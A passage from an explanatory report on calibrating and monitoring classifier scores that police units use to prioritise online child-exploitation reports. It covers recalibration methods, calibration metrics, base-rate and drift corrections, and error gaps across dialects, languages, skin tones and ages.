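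Rafe and Das left out about 2% of the answers, where the coders disagreed or found the text unclear. A police unit that did the same would test its software on easier items than its officers face. A better approach would be to have a senior reviewer settle the doubtful items.

The number of true cases in the sample matters more than its total size. Rafe and Das fitted a separate correction for a question only if it had at least 20 positive answers. In the invented unit, where 5% of items are true cases, a random sample would need about 400 items to contain 20 true cases. If true cases were as rare as NCMEC's urgent reports, about one in 400, the sample would need about 8,000 items.

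A unit can save work by reviewing a larger share of the high-scoring items. Suppose it reviews every item with a score above 0.80 and one in 20 of the rest. When it calculates any overall figure, it then has to count each reviewed item from the lower-scoring group 20 times, or the sample will greatly exaggerate how common true cases are. Unequal weights also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. In the crash study, 2,416 usable judgments carried about as much information as 1,265 equally weighted ones.

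The final test should use items newer than those used to correct the score, because the unit will apply the score to new items. A correction can only reflect the kinds of content in its sample. In computer security, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) found in *Escalate or Close* that detectors recalibrated on known kinds of web attack could confidently classify much of an unseen kind as harmless.

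### A score of 0.90 that means 32%

Suppose the invented unit has reviewed 200 items with a raw score of 0.90, and 64 of them are true cases. The observed rate is 32%, so the score is far too high. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how much the correction helps. With *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome,

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

With 0.90: (64 × 0.10² + 136 × 0.90²) / 200 = 0.554

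With 0.32: (64 × 0.68² + 136 × 0.32²) / 200 = 0.218

The improvement of 0.336 is the square of the 58-point gap between 0.90 and 0.32. The remaining 0.218 equals 0.32 × 0.68. It comes from the mixture of true and harmless items in the group, so no recalibration can remove it. Only software that can distinguish between those items would reduce it.

The corrected figure of 32% describes the 200 items as a group. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that calibration measures how often answers with a given confidence are right and does not show whether any single answer is right. Each item either is a true case or isn't, and an officer who opens one may find evidence that makes the 32% irrelevant.

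The 32% is an estimate from 200 items, and a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 26% to 39%. The unit might reasonably show officers "about a third" rather than "32.0%", which would imply more precision than the estimate has.

The simplest correction repeats this calculation across the scale. The unit divides the scores into ranges and replaces every score with the observed rate in its range. This method, called binning, assumes nothing about how the errors vary along the scale. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with *K* ranges and *n* items the average remaining error is at most √(*K*/(2*n*)), whatever the data look like. For ten ranges and 1,000 items, this limit is about 7 percentage points, and lowering it to 2 points would take 12,500 items. The limit covers the worst case, so actual results are often better. Most units will want a method that needs fewer items,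 even though it makes more assumptions.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. In the form that suits scores between 0 and 1, it first converts the raw score *p* to log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and then calculates the corrected probability *q*:

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × logit(*p*))))

Changing *a* moves all the probabilities up or down, while changing *b* makes them more or less extreme. Standard statistical software finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the reviewed outcomes. If *a* is −2.95 and *b* is 1, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 5%, 0.90 becomes 32% and 0.99 becomes 84%. A unit would see roughly this pattern if the developer had trained the software on equal numbers of true and harmless items.

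The method assumes that the right correction is a straight line in log-odds. This strong assumption lets the method work with few true cases, but it fails when the software's errors are concentrated in one part of the scale. Suppose harmless medical pictures cluster around 0.90 while scores of 0.80 and 0.99 are about right. A straight line can't correct only the scores around 0.90, so a correction for the medical pictures will make the scores on both sides less accurate.

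Skipping the conversion to log-odds can also make Platt scaling severely underestimate the probabilities of the likeliest cases, which in police work are the items that should come first. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found this in simulations of models whose developers had discarded many of the more common outcomes before training, a usual way to handle rare events. Converting to log-odds largely fixed the problem.

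### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature *T*:

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit(*p*) / *T*))

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it away from 50%. The method assumes that the software is overconfident or underconfident to the same degree for scores above and below 50%. It needs the least data of the three methods because it estimates only one number.

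Temperature scaling suits many language models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and found all of them substantially overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A temperature of 2.7 lowers a raw score of 0.99 to 0.85, and a temperature of 9.0 lowers it to 0.62. The correction reduced the average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

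But temperature scaling cannot fix the score in the example. A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 at any temperature, and a score of 0.90 can approach 0.50 but never go below it, so no temperature can lower it to 32%. When true cases are rare and the raw scores are consistently too high, a unit needs the shift that *a* provides. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues use "temperature scaling" for the version with two numbers, so a buyer should ask the supplier whether the correction includes a shift.

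Rounding can also defeat temperature scaling. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, about three quarters of Jev's answers put exactly 1.00 on one option after rounding to two decimals. The log-odds of 1.00 are infinite, so dividing them by a temperature changes nothing. Scores can also be difficult to calibrate when the software's training gave extra weight to the rare class, which can push them into two clumps. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, found that temperature scaling failed on such scores. Isotonic regression did best on four of the five models.

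### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression looks for the function *h* that makes

Σ (*h*(*p*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²

as small as possible, subject to one rule: a higher raw score must never get a lower probability. Suppose the invented unit finds these observed rates:

| Raw score | Items | True cases | Observed rate | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 25% |
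| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 64 | 32% | 32% |

The drop from 30% to 20% breaks the rule, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both the combined rate of 25%. Items with scores of 0.70 and 0.80 are now tied, and a unit that wants to keep them in order must also store the raw scores.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the software ranks items in roughly the right order, so it can correct the dip that Platt scaling cannot, as long as the observed rates keep rising with the score. But it can also fit chance variation in the sample, which is why *Labels in Extremes* (2024) recommends Platt scaling when data are scarce. If the three highest-scoring items in a sample all happen to be true cases, isotonic regression gives 100% to every later item that scores as high. A force should not show anyone that figure based on only three items.

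### Which correction to use

On the crash reports, Jev's probabilities averaged 4.8%, but only 2.7% of the answers were positive. Rafe and Das tested two corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, by fitting each on half of the reports and testing it on the other half, 50 times over. Both methods reduced the average calibration error from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Rafe and Das also fitted separate Platt corrections for 11 of the questions, which improved ten of them but made the probabilities for vehicle defects slightly worse.

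*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) made a broader comparison, with less encouraging results. It applied five correction methods to 21 kinds of model and measured log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Platt scaling improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases, although the average improvement was nearly 10%. Isotonic regression made log-loss slightly worse on average, and some of the strongest models did best with no correction.

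These models worked with tables of data instead of images or chats. The researchers also had to take the calibration items out of the training data, so some of the losses may come from having less training data. A force that buys a finished tool and calibrates it on its own items doesn't have this problem. But the results are still a good reason to include "no correction" among the options. I expect Platt scaling with the log-odds conversion to be the sensible first attempt for a unit with a few dozen true cases, and isotonic regression to be worth trying with several hundred.

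A unit that tries several corrections should choose one before it looks at the final test items. If it picks the correction that does best on those items, part of its advantage will be due to luck, and the reported error will be too low.

### Reading the test

Suppose the invented unit applies its chosen correction to 1,000 random items from the following month, and reviewers then examine all of them.

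| Corrected probability | Items | Average probability | True cases | Observed rate | Gap in points | Share of items × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 900 | 2% | 9 | 1% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10% to 40% | 60 | 25% | 18 | 30% | 5 | 0.30 |
| 40% to 70% | 28 | 50% | 14 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 70% | 12 | 90% | 9 | 75% | 15 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5.8% | 50 | 5% | | 1.38 |

A reliability diagram plots the average probability (the third column of this table) on the horizontal axis and the observed rate (the fifth column) on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the probabilities are too high, as in the top and bottom ranges here, and points above it mean that they are too low, as in the 10% to 40% range. A useful diagram also shows how many items each point represents and how uncertain its observed rate is.

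Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of items in each range:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |average probabilityₖ − observed rateₖ|

The last column adds up to 1.38 percentage points, or 0.0138. This is very low, but it depends on the choice of ranges, because errors within a range can cancel out. Suppose one range contains 50 pictures, each given a probability of 20%, of which 40% are true cases, and 50 chats, each given a probability of 40%, of which 20% are true cases. The range's average probability and observed rate are both 30%, so its gap is zero, even though every probability is wrong by 20 points.

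Narrower ranges would expose this, but each holds fewer items, so chance alone creates gaps. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) describes this as an unavoidable trade-off between detail and statistical confidence. Two suppliers' ECE figures are therefore comparable only if both suppliers used the same ranges and similar numbers of items.

A low measured error also proves less when the test is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper limit on the true binned error that holds for any data. At 95% confidence, the limit is the measured error plus √(2 × ln 20 / *n*), where *n* is the number of reviewed items. For 1,000 items this adds 0.077, so without further assumptions the invented unit can be confident only that its true error is below about 0.09. It would need about 60,000 reviewed items to reduce the added margin to 0.01.

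### Perfect calibration can be useless

In the hypothetical unit, 5% of the 10,000 items are true cases. Software that gives every item a probability of 5% is therefore perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores are useless for sorting because they are all the same.

This can distort comparisons between real models. Manokhin and Grønhaug compared 21 models, including one that always predicts the average, whatever the input. That model ranked first on one measure related to ECE.

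The Brier score shows the weakness of giving every item 5%, which results in a score of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. If the unit instead gives each flagged item the observed rate among flagged items, 48.6%, and each unflagged item the observed rate among unflagged items, 0.55%, the probabilities are also perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score falls to 0.028. The difference comes entirely from separating likely true cases from unlikely ones.

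The reverse is also common, with software sorting items well but giving badly wrong probabilities. Recalibration then corrects the probabilities but doesn't change the order. *Safety-Flag* illustrates why a buyer should test both the order and the probabilities. When the moderation models passed their least certain items to a human, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but OLMo-2-7B still had an error rate of 24.7%. Temperature scaling could not lower OLMo's error rate because it doesn't change which items the model is least certain about.

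### Overconfidence at the top

A low average error can also hide large errors among the highest scores. In the invented test, the range above 70% was off by 15 points but added 0.18 to the total of 1.38, because it contained only 12 of the 1,000 items. If only three of those 12 had been true cases, the gap would have been 65 points and the ECE would still have been just under 0.02.

Koli and Jely (2026), in *Explainable AI for Screening Abuse-Related Trauma in Bangladeshi Children*, found this problem in a proposed screening tool that uses questionnaires, children's accounts and drawings to decide which children should see a specialist first. They considered its ECE of 0.074 acceptable, but in the highest ranges the predicted risk was about 0.85 to 0.97, while the observed share was about 0.65 to 0.83. This overstatement affects the most urgent decisions, because the tool's "critical" tier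 starts at 0.75 and triggers immediate referral to a crisis centre.

The evidence has other weaknesses. All 500 cases were synthetic, because the researchers considered it unethical to collect data from abused children for an unproven prototype. They also tested stand-in models that use the same inputs, not the tool's own scoring method, and they kept no separate test set, although each prediction came from a model that had not trained on that case. The study therefore can't show how overconfident the tool would be with real children, but it does show how an average can hide overconfidence. The researchers rightly conclude that nobody should read the raw scores as probabilities, and that the scores need recalibration before anyone is shown them as probabilities.

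Few items can have a high calibrated probability when true cases are rare. The invented unit receives 500 true cases a month. If *N* items have a probability of at least 90%, they must include at least 0.9 × *N* true cases, so *N* can't exceed 555, or about one item in 18. The actual number will be much lower unless the software gives nearly every true case a very high probability. Police are most likely to act on items at the top of the scale, but a random sample contains the least evidence about those items.

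Raw scores don't have to follow this pattern. Overconfident software can place hundreds of harmless items in the highest score range, and in the trauma study the ranges with the fewest cases were in the middle, with nine to 26 each. A unit should therefore check how many cases are behind each point on the diagram before trusting it.

Nine of the 12 items were true cases, which is 75%, but a sample this small leaves the underlying rate very uncertain. By the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, the 95% interval of rates compatible with this result runs from 43% to 95%. At the lower limit, nine or more true cases out of 12 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval includes the predicted 90% but also much lower rates, so the test can't distinguish good calibration from serious overconfidence. Even ten true cases out of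 ten would put the lower limit at only 69%.

Reviewing more of these items would solve this. At 12 in 1,000, the invented unit receives about 120 a month, so by reviewing all of them it could collect 200 in less than two months. If 150 of the 200 were true cases, the observed rate would again be 75%, but the interval would narrow to between 68% and 81%, and the unit would know that 90% was too high.

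Another useful figure is the share of all items that the software gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports it alongside ECE for models that filter unsafe text. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers in that comparison but made these errors much more often than the best-calibrated model. It would help police to have separate figures for false alarms and misses, because a confident false alarm can lead to a search of an innocent person's home, while a confident miss can leave a child in danger.

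### Venn–Abers ranges

Some methods give an uncertainty estimate for each item. A Venn–Abers predictor does this by producing two probabilities instead of one. It adds the new item to the reviewed sample, labelled as harmless, and runs isotonic regression to get the first corrected probability. It then repeats the calculation with the item labelled as a true case to get the second.

In the example with 64 true cases among 200 items, a new item with a score of 0.90 would get 64/201 (31.8%) in the first calculation and 65/201 (32.3%) in the second, provided that isotonic regression keeps the group separate. With nine true cases among 12 items, the range would be wider, from 9/13 (69%) to 10/13 (77%).

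The guarantee of perfect calibration applies to only one of the two probabilities, the one calculated using the item's real outcome, and nobody knows which one that is until the item has been reviewed. The guarantee also requires the new item and the reviewed ones to be exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. A sudden change in the unit's intake would violate this.

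The range of 69% to 77% is much narrower than the 95% interval for the underlying rate, which was 43% to 95% for the 12 items. The method also doesn't guarantee that the "true probability" of this particular item lies inside the range. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) concluded that it appears impossible to base a general guarantee about calibration error on the width of the range. An investigator who sees "69% to 77%" would probably assume far more certainty than the method provides, so the range is better used by analysts to spot scores based on little evidence.

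### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. For each item the set can contain "true case", "harmless", both or occasionally neither. When it contains both, the software cannot rule out either answer at the chosen error level, and the unit could send the item to a human.

To build the sets, the unit takes *n* reviewed items that were not used in training and calculates how badly the software did on each one, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and, for 95% coverage, uses the value in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new item, the set includes every answer with a value at or below the cutoff. If the items are exchangeable, the sets contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the software is.

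The coverage guarantee is an average over all items and all the samples that the unit might have drawn, and it can be nearly worthless when true cases are rare. In the invented unit, a tool that always answered "harmless" would achieve 95% coverage, just as it would achieve high overall accuracy, and its supplier could truthfully advertise the guarantee.

The unit can instead aim for 95% coverage among true cases by calculating a separate cutoff from those cases alone. This requires at least 19 true cases in the reviewed sample, or about 380 random items in the invented unit. This guarantee is much more useful, but it is still an average over true cases, so coverage could be 99% for pictures and 70% for chats.

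### What has been tested in police work

A limited search of research preprints found no calibration test of any tool that police use to score online content. Forces or vendors may have run such tests without publishing them, and journals or official reports may contain one. Until a supplier produces its own results, a force has no good reason to assume that about 90% of the items scored at 90% are correctly flagged.

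Research on related tools often measures something other than calibration. In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) developed classifiers to help detect CSAM. The best was 90.17% accurate, but accuracy doesn't measure how often a score of 0.90 is right. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) built a grooming risk score by adding up human ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how far each grooming strategy was present in a chat. A model could reproduce those ratings perfectly without giving the probability that a child was being groomed, because the ratings measure human perceptions, not outcomes.

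The crash study is closer, because it compares a model's probabilities with blind human judgments of police text. It also revealed a problem that would affect scores for rare online dangers. Jev gives its probabilities in steps of 0.01 and, in 2.4 million answers, never returned zero. Its average probability for any event therefore can't be below 1%, even if the event occurs in only one report in 400. For 10,000 such reports, the probabilities would add up to at least 100 urgent reports when only 25 were urgent. A correction can lower the total, but it can't rank the thousands of reports that share the lowest score.

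Rafe and Das estimated that each coder spent about 3.4 hours making judgments. Abuse material would take longer and is much harder on reviewers, but many units already have reviewers who record decisions on such items every day. If these units store the software's scores alongside those decisions, much of the extra work is reviewing a random sample of the items that nobody would otherwise have opened.

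## Keeping the probability true as cases, platforms and groups differ

A calibrated score stays accurate only while new items resemble the ones used to calibrate it. Suppose the invented unit lends its software to a neighbouring force, where 1% of items are true cases instead of 5%. The software gives the same picture the same probability at both forces, but that probability is too high at the second.

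### Correcting for a different base rate

The correction is easiest in odds, the chance that an item is a true case divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. In this form, Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

odds after seeing the score = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the score is for a true case than for a harmless item. Suppose a developer trained a model on half true and half harmless items, and it gives an item 0.90. The odds were 1 to 1 before the score and 9 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 9. A force can keep this ratio and put in its own starting odds:

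At a 5% base rate: 1/19 × 9 = 0.474, which is a probability of 0.474/1.474, or 32%

At a 1% base rate: 1/99 × 9 = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.091/1.091, or 8%

For a change from any old base rate *b*₀ to a new one *b*₁,

new odds = old odds × [*b*₁ / (1 − *b*₁)] / [*b*₀ / (1 − *b*₀)]

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to medical scores, because developers often train these on a more balanced mix of patients than clinics treat. The table shows how much the starting odds matter.

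| Score from the balanced model | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.25% (one in 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 50% | 20% |

The 5% column matches the earlier example of Platt scaling, but here the unit uses two base rates to calculate the shift instead of fitting it to reviewed items.

The formula works only if the original score was calibrated for the original mix. If only 75% of the items scored 0.90 in the balanced set were true cases, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability at a 5% base rate is 14% instead of 32%. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best correction is to recalibrate the score first and then adjust it for the new mix.

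A force also has to know its own base rate. If it reviews 400 random items and finds 20 true cases, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 3% to 8%. The probability that an item scored 0.90 is a true case could then be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

Some methods estimate the new base rate without any review. The simplest uses the share of items that the software flags. With *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

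estimated base rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The invented unit normally flags 9.25% of its items, so the estimate is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. If the flagged share rose to 13.5%, the estimate would be 10%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that using all the scores instead of a single threshold outperformed two leading alternatives if the scores were calibrated first. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also starts from calibrated scores.

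These estimates can be badly wrong if the harmless items have changed. Suppose a platform starts sending a new kind of harmless picture, which doubles the software's false-positive rate to 10% while the base rate stays at 5%. The software now flags 1,400 items a month, and the formula gives a base rate of nearly 11%. The unit would conclude that 68% of its flags were correct, when the real figure had fallen to 32%.

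### When the items themselves change

The odds correction assumes that only the proportion of true cases has changed, and that true cases and harmless items each look as they did before. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which a unit receives different kinds of items but an item with given features is as likely as before to be a true case.

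Flores and colleagues consider the label-shift assumption reasonable when a hidden condition produces the visible features, as an illness produces symptoms. This description fits predicting whether an image shows abuse fairly well, but not predicting whether police will act on a report within 30 days, which also depends on how busy officers are.

A new reporting law can change both the mix of reports and what they contain. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of child sex trafficking by 323%, after the REPORT Act required US platforms to report both. Companies new to reporting chats may send more borderline ones, so a harmless report in 2025 may not look like a harmless report in 2023. A platform's new detector can have the same effect. Reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push children to harm themselves or others, rose by more than 125%, which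 NCMEC attributes largely to better reporting by companies.

An older classifier may not have been trained on AI-generated images. NCMEC has categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023. A classifier trained on photographs could score such images too high or too low, so a unit should test the classifier on them as a separate group.

Language changes too. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later in the period, but better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older meanings of words, for example interpreting "gammon" as ham rather than as a political insult.

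Much of this fall probably came simply from a drop in the share of hateful posts, from about 50% to about 29%. A reader can work out these shares from the scores of one small model, which labelled practically every post harmless. If GPT-4o's recall and false-positive rate had stayed at their 2017 levels, the lower share alone would have reduced its F1 to about 0.63.

A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues is better evidence about new words because it kept the mix fixed. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym. Six of the 20 models then classified more than 10% of the sentences differently, a problem that no base-rate correction can fix.

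Offenders can also change their wording deliberately. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes earlier work in which misspelling abusive words or putting punctuation between their letters was enough to evade a detector. Outdated word lists also cause false alarms when a listed word acquires a harmless meaning.

### A weekly routine

The invented unit receives about 2,300 items a week. Each week it should count them by sender, reporting category, language and file type, and calculate the share in each score range and the share with missing information. It should also record every change to the software or its threshold. These counts need no human review, and they would reveal a sudden batch like Amazon's within days.

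The next check compares probabilities with outcomes. Officers already open all of the roughly 213 items that the software flags each week. If the probabilities of those items add up to 104, about 104 should be true cases, though the number would usually vary by chance between 89 and 118. In the example with the new harmless pictures, the software would flag about 322 items a week. If precision had stayed the same, 157 of them would be true cases, but officers would find only 104, so the problem would be obvious in the first week.

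Misses are much harder to monitor. Suppose the unit also reviews 100 random unflagged items a week. About one unflagged item in 180 is a true case, so the reviewers will find one or none in most weeks. Over 13 weeks they would expect to find about seven, or about 21 if the rate of misses tripled. A sample of this size can reveal a serious rise in misses within a quarter but not within a week.

A unit that applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) offers a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however long it runs. It works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1, that the relationship between predictions and outcomes has changed. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the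 stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

Farran's monitor detects change, so a score that had been wrong from the start would not trigger it. In simulations, it also took much longer to detect a change that affected only part of the data. New slang in one language would be such a change, so a unit should also compare outcomes separately for its main languages and platforms.

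Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapt a factory quality-control chart, the CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations until they cross a limit. The user specifies an error to watch for, and every reviewed item then changes the running total:

new total = max(0, old total + ln(*P*₁ / *P*₀))

Here *P*₁ is the probability of the item's actual outcome if the suspected error is present, and *P*₀ is its probability if the score is right. Suppose the unit worries that items scored at 50% are really true cases only a third of the time. Every harmless item then adds ln(0.667/0.5), or 0.29, to the total, and every true case subtracts 0.41. The total keeps falling back towards zero if half the items are true cases, but climbs if only a third are. Like calibration, the chart needs only scores and outcomes,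 not access to the model.

The outcomes can drift as well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites research in which people's judgements of abusive language shifted between labelling sessions. A unit can check for this by mixing some old items into each quarter's review without telling the reviewers. If their decisions on the old items have changed, the unit should resolve the inconsistency before adjusting the software.

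What to do next depends on what has changed:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| True cases have become more or less common, but each kind looks the same | Apply the odds correction |
| Probabilities are wrong, but true cases still rank above harmless items | Recalibrate on items received since the change |
| A kind of true case now ranks among the harmless items | Retrain, and have people read that kind of item in the meantime |
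| An essential input has disappeared, or flagged items are hardly more likely to be true cases than random ones | Switch off |

Retraining usually has to wait until enough examples have arrived. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes an automatic test of whether they have. On four datasets, retraining when the test was met did at least as well as waiting for the best fixed amount of data. The test checks for predictable patterns from one observation to the next, which a queue of unrelated tips may not have. Counting the newly labelled true cases is cruder but probably safer here.

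Before it starts using the software, the unit should decide what results would lead it to switch the software off. A random selection of 213 items would contain about 11 true cases, so if the weekly flags contained only 20, the software would be adding little. Officers could then go back to ordering the queue as they did before, while the software kept scoring items in the background so that the unit could test a repair before relying on it.

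### Models that staff stopped trusting

The loss of an input helped end one of the best-documented British experiments with risk scores, at Avon and Somerset Police in England. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, an investigation by Wilding and Burgess for WIRED and Liberty Investigates, reports that the force built at least 23 predictive models. The models scored people, not content, so their error rates don't carry over to a content score, but content scores could suffer the same maintenance failures. Liberty Investigates' parent organisation supports a legal case against the force.

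One model scored children in Bristol for their risk of sexual exploitation, using police records and council data such as school absences. The police force then wanted to extend the model to its whole area, which includes five councils, but attempts to get the other councils' data stalled, and the force continued with only its own records. Council staff soon noticed that recent victims of sexual offences had lower scores than burglars, and that children they considered vulnerable were missing from the results. One employee had been methodically checking the 30 names on the list but gradually stopped.

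By June 2023, Bristol City Council had stopped using this model and a similar one for criminal exploitation. Neither the council nor the police appear to have kept records of the decision. Outside reviewers wanted to test the models but couldn't find the source code or the list of variables. The former head of the project said his staff had never relied on the scores because they neither understood nor valued them. He also said the models had mostly identified children social workers already knew. The missing data is therefore a better explanation for the sudden fall in quality than for the staff not using the scores.

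The force also released performance figures for 13 models. One that predicted burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years. The force said that it had never deployed this model and that an automated audit had kept processing an old file. A precision below 10% is hard to judge without the base rate. If one person in 500 commits a burglary, a precision of 8% would be 40 times better than random selection. Still, an audit counts as monitoring only if someone has to act on its results.

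### Error rates by dialect, language, skin tone and age

A score can be accurate on average but inaccurate for some groups. The evidence is strongest for text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises 2019 research in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so part of the problem lay in the training labels.

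More recent models show similar patterns. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios compare scores, so they don't show how many more harmless posts the model would flag at a given threshold. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English.

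Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems in 11 languages. They used harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as posts that quote hate speech to criticise it, and hateful statements without slurs or open insults. The table gives results for the two strongest systems, the larger Qwen3Guard model and PolyGuard, a moderation model trained for 17 languages including these four.

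| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems protected Hindi speakers least, but somebody who checked only false positives would conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best. The false-positive rates are high partly because the harmless items were chosen to be difficult, and neither model was built to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety-detection systems. Even so, the difference between 9% and 77% is too large for a force to assume that a tool tested in English works in other languages.

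The available evidence on skin tone comes from other uses of image analysis. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compared three networks and found that false-positive rates differed by 12 to 19 percentage points across three skin-tone groups. The gaps grew to 20 to 29 points with six groups. Some of that growth may be chance, because the gap between the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates tends to widen as groups are added. *TrustSkin* (2025) adds that lighting, cameras and annotators all affect which skin-tone group a picture is assigned to.

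Apparent age matters because it can decide whether an explicit image is illegal. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites tests by NIST, the American standards institute, in which even the best facial algorithms of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. With an error of that size, a 16-year-old can be classed as an adult. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found much smaller errors for children up to five, averaging nine months, but estimates generally moved towards the middle of the age range. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) found larger errors for female faces in every ethnic group except Asians. These tests used ordinary face pictures, whereas abuse images often show faces unclearly or not at all.

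To measure such gaps in its own tool, a force needs many labelled items. If the usual error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 cases per group to detect a rate 10 points higher, according to Sabadin and colleagues, and about 800 to detect a difference of five points. In the invented unit, a language that accounts for 5% of true cases would supply 25 a month, so collecting 200 would take eight months even if reviewers found every one. With too few cases, chance alone can make some languages look worse than others. Ten groups with identical true error rates of 10% and 100 cases each would show an average gap of 9.2 points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

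### Equal precision or equal false-positive rates

Even a carefully calibrated tool can't treat groups equally by every measure if their base rates differ. Suppose the invented unit receives 10,000 items from each of two groups, and its software has 80% recall and 50% precision for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| True cases flagged | 800 | 160 |
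| Harmless items flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 800 of 9,000 (8.9%) | 160 of 9,800 (1.6%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless item from group A is more than five times as likely to be flagged. If the unit instead gave both groups a false-positive rate of 5% and kept recall at 80%, precision would be 64% for group A and 25% for group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship in one equation. With *b* for the base rate,

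false-positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and recall, their false-positive rates must differ. The unit could equalise precision and the false-positive rate only by letting recall differ. To match group B's false-positive rate of 1.6% in this example, it would have to find only 15% of the true cases in group A.

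Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probabilities without a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, true cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do harmless cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

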